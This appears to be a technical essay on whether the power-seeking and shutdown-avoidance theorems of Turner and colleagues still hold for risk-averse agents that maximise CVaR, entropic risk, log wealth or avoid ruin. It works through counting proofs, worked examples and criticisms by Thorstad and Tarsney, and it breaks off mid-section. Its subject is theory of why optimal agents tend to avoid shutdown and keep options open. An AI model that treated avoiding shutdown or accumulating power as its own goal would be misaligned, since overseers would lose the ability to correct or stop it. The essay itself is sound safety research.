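# Whether power-seeking theorems hold for risk-averse and ruin-averse agents

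## What the power-seeking theorems say and what they assume

Power-seeking theorems show that, in many environments, most possible goals make it optimal for an agent to stay active and keep its options open. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 had argued informally that agents with very different goals would pursue survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and most later results of this kind build on their model.

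The agent in these theorems maximises expected reward, so it values a one-in-twenty chance of 1,000 the same as a sure 50. Many decision-makers do not choose this way. An investor may look first at the worst outcomes, and an insurer may care most about staying solvent. No published theorem appears to settle whether the results hold for all such agents, or whether caution makes an agent more or less inclined to keep its options open.

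### The model and a small example

A Markov decision process (MDP) models choice over time. It consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the state is the game screen. A policy specifies which action the agent takes, and a stationary policy specifies the same action every time the agent is in the same state.

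A reward function gives each state a number. The return is the total reward along one trajectory, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1/2, a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as an immediate one. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. In the standard theory, an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

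Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with an environment that has eight states. The agent starts at S, where it has three moves. One leads to a terminal state, which represents shutdown and which the agent can never leave. Going left leads through L0 to L1 or L2, and going right leads through R0 to R1 or R2. No path leads back to S or from one side to the other. On the right, the agent can stay in R1, stay in R2, or move between them. On the left, it can stay in L1 or move between L1 and L2, but it cannot stay in L2, because it must return to L1 on the next step.

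The theory describes the agent's options by visit distributions. A visit distribution lists the expected discounted time that a policy spends in each state:

f = Σ γ^t · (probability of being in each state at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

If γ = 1/2 and the agent starts in L1, staying there yields 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 discounted units of time in L1. Alternating yields 4/3 units in L1 and 2/3 in L2. A policy's value is the time in each state times that state's reward, summed over all states, or V = f · r. The agent can choose between those two visit distributions from L1. It has three from R1, since it can stay, alternate, or move to R2 and remain there. It has only one from the terminal state.

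### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best value the agent can obtain from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front converts the total into reward per step.

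Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the terminal state the agent has no choice, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. From R1 the agent settles in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so R1's POWER is 2/3 at every discount factor. For a patient agent, L1's POWER is between these two values. On every second step the agent can take the better of L1's and L2's rewards, and on the steps between it must take L1's reward, so L1's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

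These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If all the reward is on the terminal state, that state has the most POWER. A general claim that right is better than left therefore requires a comparison that does not depend on choosing a particular distribution.

### Counting over an orbit

The comparison uses a relabelling of states. Swap the names L1 and R1, and likewise L2 and R2. The two visit distributions available from L1 then become two of the three available from R1. In the terminology of the theorems, R1's set of options contains a copy of L1's. (The relabelling must be one that undoes itself when applied twice.)

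The same swap acts on reward functions. If L1 and L2 carry reward 1 and every other state carries 0, L1 is worth 1/(1 − γ) and R1 is worth 0; after the swap, these values are reversed. A reward function's orbit is the set of all versions of it that such permutations can produce. An inequality holds for most reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy its reverse. Turner and colleagues also define orbits for probability distributions over reward functions, of which a single known reward function is a special case.

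A hand count, which is not in the paper, illustrates this. There are 28 ways to put reward 1 on two of the eight states and 0 on the rest. At γ = 0.9, shutdown is best in the 7 cases where the terminal state has a reward. Going right is strictly best in 10 cases, going left in 8, and the two tie in the other 3. Right is best more often because of the two cases that pair L2 with R1 or R2, since the agent can stay in R1 or R2 but not in L2. If only one state has a reward, right and left are each strictly best in three cases, which "at least as many" allows.

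### What the theorems establish

Proposition 6.9 generalises the comparison of left and right. It concerns an agent in a state s with two actions, a and b, where the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after b. Given that, there are two conclusions, each with its own condition:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking b, then for most reward distributions a leads to at least as much expected POWER as b.
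- If the agent can get from s to the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those two actions, or an action with identical effects, then for most reward distributions a is at least as likely as b to be optimal.

Both conclusions hold at every discount factor. If action a also offers another visit distribution that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claims fail for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the advantage is strict. The proof uses the fact that whenever a reward function makes left strictly better, its swapped version makes right strictly better, and that no two reward functions share a swapped version.

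The two conclusions are separate because a move that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but under uniformly distributed rewards the move toward less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER is an average, so a few very good outcomes can raise it without making the move toward it optimal more often.

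Proposition 6.9 does not cover shutdown in the eight-state environment. The agent reaches the terminal state in one step, but both other routes pass through an entrance first, so neither contains a copy of the route to shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) nevertheless applies the result to shutdown at every discount factor, and a second count shows why that fails. If one state has reward 0 and the other seven have reward 1, shutdown is strictly better than left when the 0 falls on L0 or L1, left is strictly better when it falls on the terminal state, and the two tie in the other five positions. Shutdown is therefore strictly better than left for twice as many reward functions in this orbit as the reverse.

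To analyse shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise average reward per step, the limiting case γ = 1. Passing through an entrance then has no effect on the average, which depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. They call these shares a recurrent state distribution. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these distributions, D and D′, both available from the same state. D must contain a copy of D′, and any distribution outside D and D′ that could be uniquely best must not include any state that appears in D or D′. If both conditions hold, then for most reward distributions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal recurrent state distribution.

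Corollary 6.14 applies this to 1-cycles, which are states where an agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least two 1-cycles with certainty, then for most reward distributions, ending up somewhere other than a given 1-cycle is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in it. With a third 1-cycle available, the reverse claim fails. The corollary is about where the agent stays, not which states it passes through, so a robot may well cross the centre of a room without staying there. An agent can't pass through a terminal state, so for most reward functions a patient agent avoids it altogether. In the eight-state environment, the agent can stay forever in the terminal state, L1, R1 or R2. Shutdown is average-optimal only if the terminal state has the highest reward of these four, which is true for a quarter of the reward functions in any orbit where every state has a different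 reward.

Pac-Man illustrates the corollary at a larger scale. The example keeps the game's rules but replaces its score with any reward function over screens. When a ghost catches the player, the game permanently enters a "game over" state. In the position Turner and colleagues consider, going left means immediate death, while other directions keep thousands of long-run patterns within reach. For most reward functions, it is therefore average-optimal not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

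### How much the count shows

Researchers dispute whether such counts predict anything about actual agents. Thorstad considers an agent that assigns a reward of 3 to the terminal state, 2 each to L1 and L2, 1 each to R1 and R2, and 0 to everything else. This agent shuts itself down. If the rewards of the terminal state and R2 were swapped, it would go right, but the original agent acts on its own values, not the permuted ones. The permuted version matters only if training could easily have produced it, and the model does not describe training. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, noting that their count gives all members of an orbit equal weight, while designers try to choose good reward functions.

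Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with a large, fully connected and harmless network of states that the agent can never leave. The same theorems then imply that most reward functions send the agent into the network. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all those states alike, then counting shutdown as one state among many looks equally arbitrary. Alexander Turner has also criticized his own informal introduction to the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In a note added in May 2023, he called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

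*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies a different limit. For finite decision trees and arbitrary utility functions over final outcomes, it proves that no suitable notion of power ranks every pair of options, so convergence on power yields no prediction in many situations.

The objections about training and about how to divide the world into states are serious, but they apply whatever the agent's attitude to risk. They leave open how the count changes when the objective changes.

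### Where expected reward enters

The theorems use expected reward in three places. The most basic is the formula V = f · r, which makes value linear in the visit distribution f. Since f averages over chance, two policies with the same expected visits have the same value, however widely their returns vary. For example, suppose state W has reward 1 and state X has reward 0. One policy alternates between them forever and always averages 1/2 per step. Another tosses a fair coin once and then stays in W or X forever depending on the result, earning either 1 or 0 per step. Both policies spend half their time in each state in expectation, so the formula gives them the same value, but a risk-averse agent would prefer the first.

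Assuming that agents maximize expected reward also justifies dropping dominated visit distributions, which are those that no reward function makes uniquely best. For example, alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated because settling in the better of the two is never worse. Turner and colleagues prove that removing dominated distributions leaves the best obtainable value unchanged, which lets them ignore these distributions when checking for copies.

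Under risk aversion, the deletion can remove the best option. Suppose there are two more states, Y with reward 1 and Z with reward 0. Policy A tosses a coin and is locked into W or X, policy B does the same with Y and Z, and policy C cycles through all four states. C's expected visits to each state are the average of A's and B's, so C's expected reward can never exceed both of theirs. With these rewards, all three policies have an expected average of 1/2 per step, but a risk-averse agent prefers C because only C guarantees that average.

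The remaining assumption is that the agent follows a stationary policy, which means it acts the same way whenever it is in the same state. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward loses nothing under this restriction, and the proof of Proposition 6.9 relies on this. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, repeat a three-state example in which a risk-averse agent does best by taking a safer gamble once and a richer one from then on, which no stationary policy can do.

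### Four other objectives

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz introduce risk aversion with a choice between a 5% chance of 1,000 (otherwise nothing) and a guaranteed 50. Both options have a mean of 50, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. Four other objectives distinguish between the two options.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst α share of cases. At α = 10%, the gamble's CVaR is 0 because the worst tenth of cases all pay nothing. It remains 0 at every level up to 95% and equals the mean only at 100%.

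The entropic risk score of a random return X is −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)], where a larger β means more aversion to risk. If X is 1,000 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, then with β = 0.01 the expectation is 0.95 + 0.05·e^(−10) ≈ 0.95, and the score is about −100 · ln 0.95 ≈ 5.1. With β = 0.001, the score is about 32.

An agent with a log-wealth objective maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, so the value it places on a gamble depends on how much it already owns. If the agent starts with 100, its expected log wealth after the gamble is 0.95 · ln 100 + 0.05 · ln 1,100 ≈ ln 112.7, which makes the gamble worth the same as a sure gain of 12.7. The gamble is worth 47.8 to an agent that starts with 10,000.

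Ruin is entry into a state of loss from which the agent cannot recover, and a ruin-minimising agent tries to make this as unlikely as possible. The gamble alone cannot cause ruin, but suppose the agent has no other money and will die if it cannot pay a bill after the draw. If the bill is 40, the gamble leads to ruin with probability 0.95 and the sure 50 is safe. If the bill is 60, taking the sure 50 guarantees ruin, so the gamble is the better choice.

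| Objective | 1,000 with probability 0.05 | A sure 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 50 | 50 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | 50 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 5.1 | 50 |
| Log wealth, starting from 100 (equivalent sure gain) | 12.7 | 50 |
| Probability of ruin, bill of 40 | 95% | 0% |
| Probability of ruin, bill of 60 | 95% | 100% |

The last row shows that aversion to ruin is not always aversion to risk. An agent already facing ruin may do best to gamble.

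### Majority and strength

Whether the theorems hold under a different objective involves two questions. The first is whether a majority of reward functions still favors the action with more options, in the sense that in every orbit at least as many reward functions make that action strictly better as make it strictly worse. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extended majority results of this kind from optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures.

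The other question is whether the pull toward options becomes stronger or weaker. In the orbit of 28 reward functions, ten favored right and eight favored left. A different objective could change that split to twelve and six, or to nine each, and the majority claim would hold in either case. The pull can also be measured by how much reward an agent would give up to keep an extra option. The gap in POWER between 2/3 and 1/2 is a risk-neutral benchmark for that amount.

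Every move in the eight-state environment has a certain result, so every policy has a single certain return. CVaR, entropic risk and log wealth all rank certain returns by size, as expected reward does (for log wealth, as long as wealth stays positive), so using any of these three objectives changes neither of the earlier results. They can differ from expected reward only where chance affects what the agent gets. A ruin-minimising agent can differ even without chance, because it is indifferent between any two returns that keep it solvent.

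## Why the counting proof survives many changes of objective

Researchers have extended the counting theorems in several directions, but apparently not to risk-sensitive objectives. The summary of formal results in *The Veto Variable* (2026) covers optimal policies, a broad class of other decision rules, goals that agents learn in training, and measurements in small simulated environments, but not CVaR, entropic risk or ruin. The closest practical proposal is *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, which concerns one shape of goal rather than a count over an orbit. Forethought wants companies to train AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last, so that they prefer a modest guaranteed share to a gamble on taking over.

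The missing step is fairly short because the proof in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) assumes very little about how an agent scores its options.

### Worlds without chance

In any deterministic environment, as in the eight-state one, agents that maximise CVaR or entropic risk rank deterministic policies exactly as a risk-neutral agent does.

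An agent could still create risk by choosing between policies at random, but this never raises the best score it can obtain. If the best certain return is m, every trajectory the agent might follow returns at most m, so its CVaR and entropic scores are also at most m. The best obtainable score is therefore the same for all three objectives, and so is every count over an orbit.

The Pac-Man result therefore also holds for agents that maximise CVaR or entropic risk, as long as the ghosts' moves are determined by the state of the game. For most reward functions over screens, a patient agent of either kind avoids the ghost.

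### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and colleagues' original proof concerns agents that choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property they call retargetability, and explain it with a simplified version of Pac-Man that has three final outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. Suppose an agent assigns these outcomes the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit does in the other four. If death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the cherry's produces an order that favors survival, and swapping it with the apple's produces a different order that also favors survival.

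The general definition uses a function f(X | θ), which gives the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X. The parameter θ may be a utility function, or it may be a setting in a training process. The rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ with the following property:

whenever f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), it is also true that f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

Whenever the agent favours A, the same relabelling makes it favour B. An agent that chooses death whatever its utilities lacks this property, because no relabelling changes its choice.

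Many poor decision-makers do have this property. An agent that picks the outcome with the lowest utility gets fruit in four of the six orders. An agent that chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility also gets fruit in four of the six, with probability above 99%. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3. It always gets fruit in the two orders where death has utility 0 and is equally likely to get fruit or death in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

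The three-outcome example also shows how the size of the majority depends on the number of options. Suppose n permutations each redirect the agent from A to B, and no two of them produce the same parameter, even from different starting parameters. If k members of an orbit favor A, the permutations turn them into n·k distinct members that favor B, so in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favor B as favor A. In the example, n is 2 because there is one swap for each fruit. Turner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if B had 500 times as many options as A, at least 500 times as many reward functions would favor B, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved it.

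The factor n requires B to contain n copies of A, meaning that there are n relabellings, each its own inverse, and each carries A onto a different part of B while leaving the other copies where they are. The paper applies this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. An agent that maximises the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000 can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying. Here n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down. For every reward function over screens, at least n times as many of its permuted versions make the agent leave the room as make it stay.

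Retargetability can also fail for a learning algorithm. In another version of the game, the reward is a weighted count of the items the agent holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, does not explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of weights can send it elsewhere. A better explorer might find the sword a few rooms away. It would then stay in the first room if the weights favored the key there, and leave if the weights of the key and sword were swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

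### From expected utility to risk measures

Theorem A.13 covers every decision rule under which the probability of choosing from a subset of C, the set of all lotteries available to the agent, depends only on how many lotteries the subset and C contain and on the expected utilities of those lotteries. Suppose A and B are subsets of C, B contains n copies of A, and the relabellings involved leave C as a whole unchanged. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many utility functions make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A as the reverse. The paper works through seven such rules, including minimising expected utility and drawing several lotteries at random and taking the best, but none of the seven is a risk measure.

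Entropic risk fits this theorem after a change of utility function, because maximising −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)] is the same as maximising the expected value of −exp(−βX). CVaR does not fit it under any utility function. For example, an agent that maximises CVaR at the 50% level prefers a lottery that pays 10 with probability 3/4 (otherwise 0) to a sure 3, since the worst half of the lottery's cases average 5. If a coin toss then decides whether the agent receives its chosen option or nothing, at least half of all cases pay 0 for either option, so both score 0 and the agent is indifferent. An agent that maximised expected utility would keep its preference, because the coin toss only halves the difference in expected utility between the two options.

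However, the proof of Theorem A.13 uses expected utility only to establish two other facts, and its supporting Lemmas B.9 and B.10 need nothing more than these:

- **Invariance under joint permutation.** Relabelling the outcomes in the lotteries and in the utility function in the same way leaves the agent's probability of choosing from a set unchanged.
- **Monotonicity.** Adding lotteries to a set never makes the agent less likely to choose from that set, while C stays the same.

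Every law-invariant risk measure has both properties when the set of lotteries is fixed. *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) notes that CVaR and entropic risk are law-invariant. The derivation below uses the same argument as Turner and Tadepalli's proof but is not in their paper.

Let a lottery x give each outcome o a probability x(o), and let u give each outcome a return u(o). Let ρ(x, u) be the score that the risk measure assigns to the resulting random return, and let M(X, u) be the best score of any lottery in the set X. Suppose B contains copies B₁, …, Bₙ of A through the relabellings φ₁, …, φₙ.

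1. *Relabelling changes no scores.* The relabelled lottery φ·x gives outcome φ(o) the probability x(o), and the relabelled returns φ·u give it the return u(o). Each probability is therefore still attached to the same return, and the distribution of the return is the same as before. A law-invariant measure depends on nothing else, so ρ(φ·x, φ·u) = ρ(x, u), and M(φ·X, φ·u) = M(X, u).

2. *More lotteries never lower the best score.* If X is part of Y, the best lottery in X is also in Y, so M(X, u) ≤ M(Y, u).

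3. *Each relabelling redirects the agent.* Suppose A is strictly better under u, so that M(A, u) > M(B, u). After relabelling, the copy Bᵢ has the score that A had, so M(B, φᵢ·u) ≥ M(Bᵢ, φᵢ·u) = M(A, u). Meanwhile A has the score that Bᵢ had, so M(A, φᵢ·u) = M(Bᵢ, u) ≤ M(B, u). B is therefore strictly better under φᵢ·u.

4. *No case counts twice.* Suppose two relabellings gave the same result v, with v = φᵢ·u = φⱼ·u′, where u and u′ both favor A. Since φᵢ leaves Bⱼ in place, M(Bⱼ, v) = M(Bⱼ, u), which is less than M(A, u) = M(Bᵢ, v). The same reasoning with i and j exchanged gives M(Bᵢ, v) < M(Bⱼ, v). Both cannot be true.

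So in every orbit, at least n times as many assignments of returns make B strictly better as make A strictly better. The argument doesn't depend on the agent disliking risk, so it also holds for an agent that loves risk, maximises its median return, or considers only the worst case. It does not hold for a rule that refers to particular outcomes by name, such as "never choose the cherry", because relabelling the cherry would change what the rule forbids.

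The set of lotteries must be fixed, which means the agent chooses a complete plan at the start and scores it once. If the agent can change its plan partway through, an extra option can leave a CVaR maximiser worse off, so monotonicity fails.

A small example shows the bound at work. There are six outcomes and three lotteries, each a fair coin toss between two outcomes. Set A contains the toss between outcomes 1 and 2. Set B contains the toss between 3 and 4 and the toss between 5 and 6, so it contains two copies of A. Some of the outcomes have a return of 1 and the others 0. CVaR at the 50% level is then the worse of a toss's two outcomes, whereas expected return is their average. A count by hand gives these totals:

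| Outcomes with return 1 | Expected return: B better / A better / tied | CVaR, worst 50%: B better / A better / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 6 |
| 2 | 6 / 1 / 8 | 2 / 1 / 12 |
| 3 | 8 / 4 / 8 | 8 / 4 / 8 |
| 4 | 9 / 4 / 2 | 9 / 4 / 2 |
| 5 | 2 / 0 / 4 | 2 / 0 / 4 |

In every row, B is better at least twice as often as A under both objectives. Switching to CVaR matters only when good outcomes are scarce, and then it mostly turns preferences into ties. With one good outcome, the cautious agent has no reason to prefer either set, because every toss might give it 0. With two, B's advantage shrinks from 6:1 to 2:1. The majority still holds in those orbits, but the tendency to favor options is weaker.

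### Where visit distributions fall short

The derivation concerns lotteries over outcomes, where each outcome has a definite return. The original theorems for MDPs compare visit distributions, which don't determine how much the return varies.

An agent starts in state S, which has reward 0. A fair coin toss sends it to H, which has reward 1, or T, which has reward 0. At each later step, the agent can stay where it is or toss again to decide between H and T. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent always stays, its return is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 if the first toss sends it to H and 0 if it sends it to T, so the mean and standard deviation are both 4.5.

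If the agent tosses again at every step, the mean is still 4.5, but good and bad steps largely cancel. The variance of each toss is 1/4, and the toss t steps ahead counts with weight γ^t. The variance of the return is therefore

¼ · (0.9² + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + …) = ¼ · 0.81/0.19 ≈ 1.07,

which makes the standard deviation about 1.03. Both policies spend an expected 1 discounted unit of time in S, 4.5 in H and 4.5 in T. The formula V = f · r cannot tell them apart under any reward function. CVaR at the 50% level can, since it is 0 for the single toss and about 3.7 for the repeated tosses.

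This difference can reverse a majority. Suppose an agent in S has three actions. *Left* leads to L1 or L2, chosen by a new coin toss at every step. The other two actions go right. One leads to R1 or R2 and the other to R3 or R4, each by a single toss, and the agent then stays where it lands forever. The three actions have the same visit distribution apart from the names of the states, so the actions on the right contain two copies of *left*.

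There are 21 ways to put reward 1 on two of these seven states and 0 on the rest. With γ = 0.9, the results are as follows:

| Objective | Right better | Left better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 2 | 11 | 8 |

The theorem holds for the risk-neutral agent. The CVaR maximiser prefers right only when both rewards fall on the same pair, R1 and R2 or R3 and R4, because otherwise either toss on the right might leave it with nothing. On the left, a reward on one state is enough to give it a score of 3.7. It prefers left, which has fewer options, in 11 of the 13 cases where it has a preference, so the majority theorem for visit distributions is false for this agent.

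The argument holds under a stronger condition that compares trajectory distributions, which give the probability of every complete sequence of states, instead of visit distributions. Under this condition, B contains a copy of A when a relabelling of states φ that is its own inverse turns every trajectory distribution in A into one in B. φ turns a trajectory through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on into one through φ(s₀), φ(s₁), φ(s₂) and so on, which collects the same reward at each step under the relabelled reward function. The whole distribution of the return therefore stays the same, and the four steps above remain valid. The seven-state environment fails this condition because no relabelling turns a path that switches between L1 and L2 into one that stays in R1.

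Copies of trajectory distributions are always also copies of visit distributions, because a trajectory distribution determines its visit distribution. The reverse holds only in special cases. In a deterministic environment, copies of visit distributions are enough, because two trajectories with the same visits have the same return.

Building risk aversion into the reward function and then applying the original theorem does not, in general, avoid the need for the stronger condition. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no reward that depends only on the current step can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse utilities of the total return (exponential, isoelastic and quadratic). One reason is that whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Sets A and B must therefore include policies that respond to the past, as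 well as those that the original theorems discard as dominated.

The condition is demanding, but it holds wherever the larger set of options includes a region that works exactly like the smaller one, including its chance events. A second casino with the same games as the first would qualify, even if it also had a few others. The condition is less likely to hold when the extra options carry different risks, or when the agent must take a risk to reach them.

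### What a majority can show about an agent

The result for law-invariant measures has the same form as the original theorems, so objections to that form apply to it too. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes three claims: that some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals; that a wide range of agents would pursue them; and, most strongly, that agents would pursue them so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad points out that the money from robbing a bank would be useful to almost anyone, but most people have other values that stop them from robbing one. On this reading, theorems about keeping options open may support the second claim but provide little support for the third.

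The same paper discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides resources among regions of the universe and drains the regions it cares little about. Thorstad suggests that designers might make such trade-offs less attractive by giving the agent bounded utilities, moral constraints or an aversion to risk. The derivation above gives some reason to doubt that risk aversion would help in Turner and colleagues' model. When the options on one side contain true copies of those on the other, no degree of aversion to risk in the return removes the majority.

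The factor n does not resolve Thorstad's earlier objection that permuted goals matter only if training could easily have produced them. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad imagines a person who can help an old woman across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more permutations of the person's values that favor a crime, but does not make this person any more likely to have become a criminal.

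Turner and Tadepalli partly answer this objection, because their parameter θ can be a reward setting in a training process. Retargetability then becomes a claim about what training would produce if designers swapped the rewards, and experiments can test it. That claim does not cover which rewards designers are likely to choose. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power, and they name three situations in which the results would not be worrying or would not apply: the system shares human interests, its decision rule is not retargetable, or its rule is retargetable over immediate actions but not over final outcomes.

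The last exception can reverse a prediction. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. An agent that assigns utilities to final outcomes will climb down under most utility functions, because most outcomes require it to be alive. An agent that assigns utilities directly to its first move will choose one of the other four moves under most utility functions, and die. The counting argument is the same in both cases, but the utilities are assigned to different things, and knowing that an agent is risk-averse doesn't tell us which assignment is right.

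Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* already covers some risk-averse agents, because it allows any utility function over final outcomes. If the outcomes are sums of money, the function can be logarithmic, which makes the agent averse to gambles over money. Tarsney proves that when one branch of a decision tree offers a relabelled version of every lottery available in another, an agent with a randomly generated utility function is at least as likely to choose the first branch as the second. His condition on the branches is close to the condition that one set contains a copy of another.

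This result concerns random utility functions, which limits what it implies about risk-averse agents. Tarsney assumes that every permutation of a utility function is as likely as the original. Take three outcomes that pay 1, 10 and 100, with logarithmic utilities (to base 10) of 0, 1 and 2. Of the six ways to assign these utilities to the outcomes, five make the agent prefer some smaller sum to a larger one. A result that holds for most of these permutations therefore need not hold for agents that want money but dislike gambling for it. It also does not settle whether the training that Forethought proposes would work.

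Tarsney's framework also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption, so it does not cover CVaR. The transfer argument extends only the weak form of the result ("at least as likely") to CVaR, and only if the agent commits to a complete strategy at the start.

Even for expected utility, the weak form is sometimes the strongest result available. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is extra. The extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely than going up, because the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and each preference is equally likely. A risk measure that respects "more is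 better" cannot reverse either choice, since the lotteries differ only in how they divide a fixed probability between those two outcomes.

In many pairs of options, neither option contains a copy of the other, and which one the agent prefers depends on what kind of goals it has. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of control. With four outcomes, the agent can either rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. If three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, ruling out the bad outcome guarantees 1, while raising the probability of a good one yields an expected 5/6. If only one outcome is worth 1, ruling out a bad outcome yields an expected 1/3, while raising the probability of the good one yields 1/2. The agent therefore prefers to rule out a bad outcome when most outcomes satisfy it, and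 to make a good one more likely when few do.

CVaR changes this comparison. At the 50% level, the easy-to-please agent scores 1 for ruling out the bad outcome and 2/3 for promoting a good one, so it prefers ruling out the bad outcome more strongly than before. The hard-to-please agent scores 0 either way, because at least half of its cases are bad with either kind of control. It therefore no longer has a reason to prefer the option that makes its one good outcome more likely.

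## Entropic risk: the closest fit to the original theorems

Unlike a CVaR maximiser, an entropic agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, the exponential −exp(−βX). The logarithm in the entropic score only converts this expected utility back into units of reward. The score is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. Howard and Matheson (1972) called this amount the certain equivalent when they brought the objective to MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*.

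For small β, the score is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, the score approaches the worst possible return. In *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) trained a policy to divide money among 30 assets, where assets with higher average returns also carried more risk. Raising β from 0.1 to 10 narrowed the spread of returns and lowered their mean.

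### Final outcomes

When each outcome o has a definite return u(o), the agent's utility for it is v(o) = −exp(−βu(o)). This transformation applies to each outcome separately, so swapping the returns of two outcomes and then transforming them gives the same result as transforming them first and then swapping. Each member of the orbit of u therefore corresponds to exactly one member of the orbit of v. The entropic agent with returns u makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser with utilities v, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem for expected utility applies as published, at every β.

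If outcomes have only two possible returns, β has no effect on the counts either. A straight line passes through any two points, so the exponential utility is a rescaled version of the return. In the earlier example of three coin tosses between outcomes worth 0 or 1, the entropic agent's preferences always match the risk-neutral agent's, while CVaR turned many of those preferences into ties.

With more than two returns, the majority holds but its size can change. Suppose set A offers outcome 1 for certain. Set B offers a choice between outcome 2 for certain and a fair coin toss between outcomes 3 and 4. B contains a copy of A, plus a gamble. The four outcomes have returns of 0, 1, 2 and 6 in some order, and a hand count over the 24 orders gives these totals:

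| β | B better | A better |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.24 to 0.66 | 16 | 8 |
| Above 0.66 | 14 | 10 |

A toss between 0 and 6 has a mean of 3, but it beats a sure 2 only if β is below about 0.24. A toss between 1 and 6 beats a sure 2 if β is below about 0.66. At higher β, the gamble helps only when both of its outcomes are better than the sure ones or nearly so, and B's advantage falls from 3:1 to 7:5. The advantage never disappears, because the copy of A guarantees B at least a tie in the count.

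These values of β depend on the unit of reward. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, point out that an entropic agent may prefer one gamble when profits are in dollars and another when they are in cents. Multiplying every return by 10 has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by 10. For example, β = 0.1 gives the 18:6 split above, but would give 14:10 if the returns were 0, 10, 20 and 60. The majority holds in any unit, but its size depends on the unit as well as on β.

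### Discounted return

In an MDP that runs over many steps, the exponential applies to the return of the whole trajectory:

exp(−β(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)) = exp(−βr₀) · exp(−βγr₁) · exp(−βγ²r₂) · …

This is a product over steps, so the formula V = f · r no longer gives the agent's objective.

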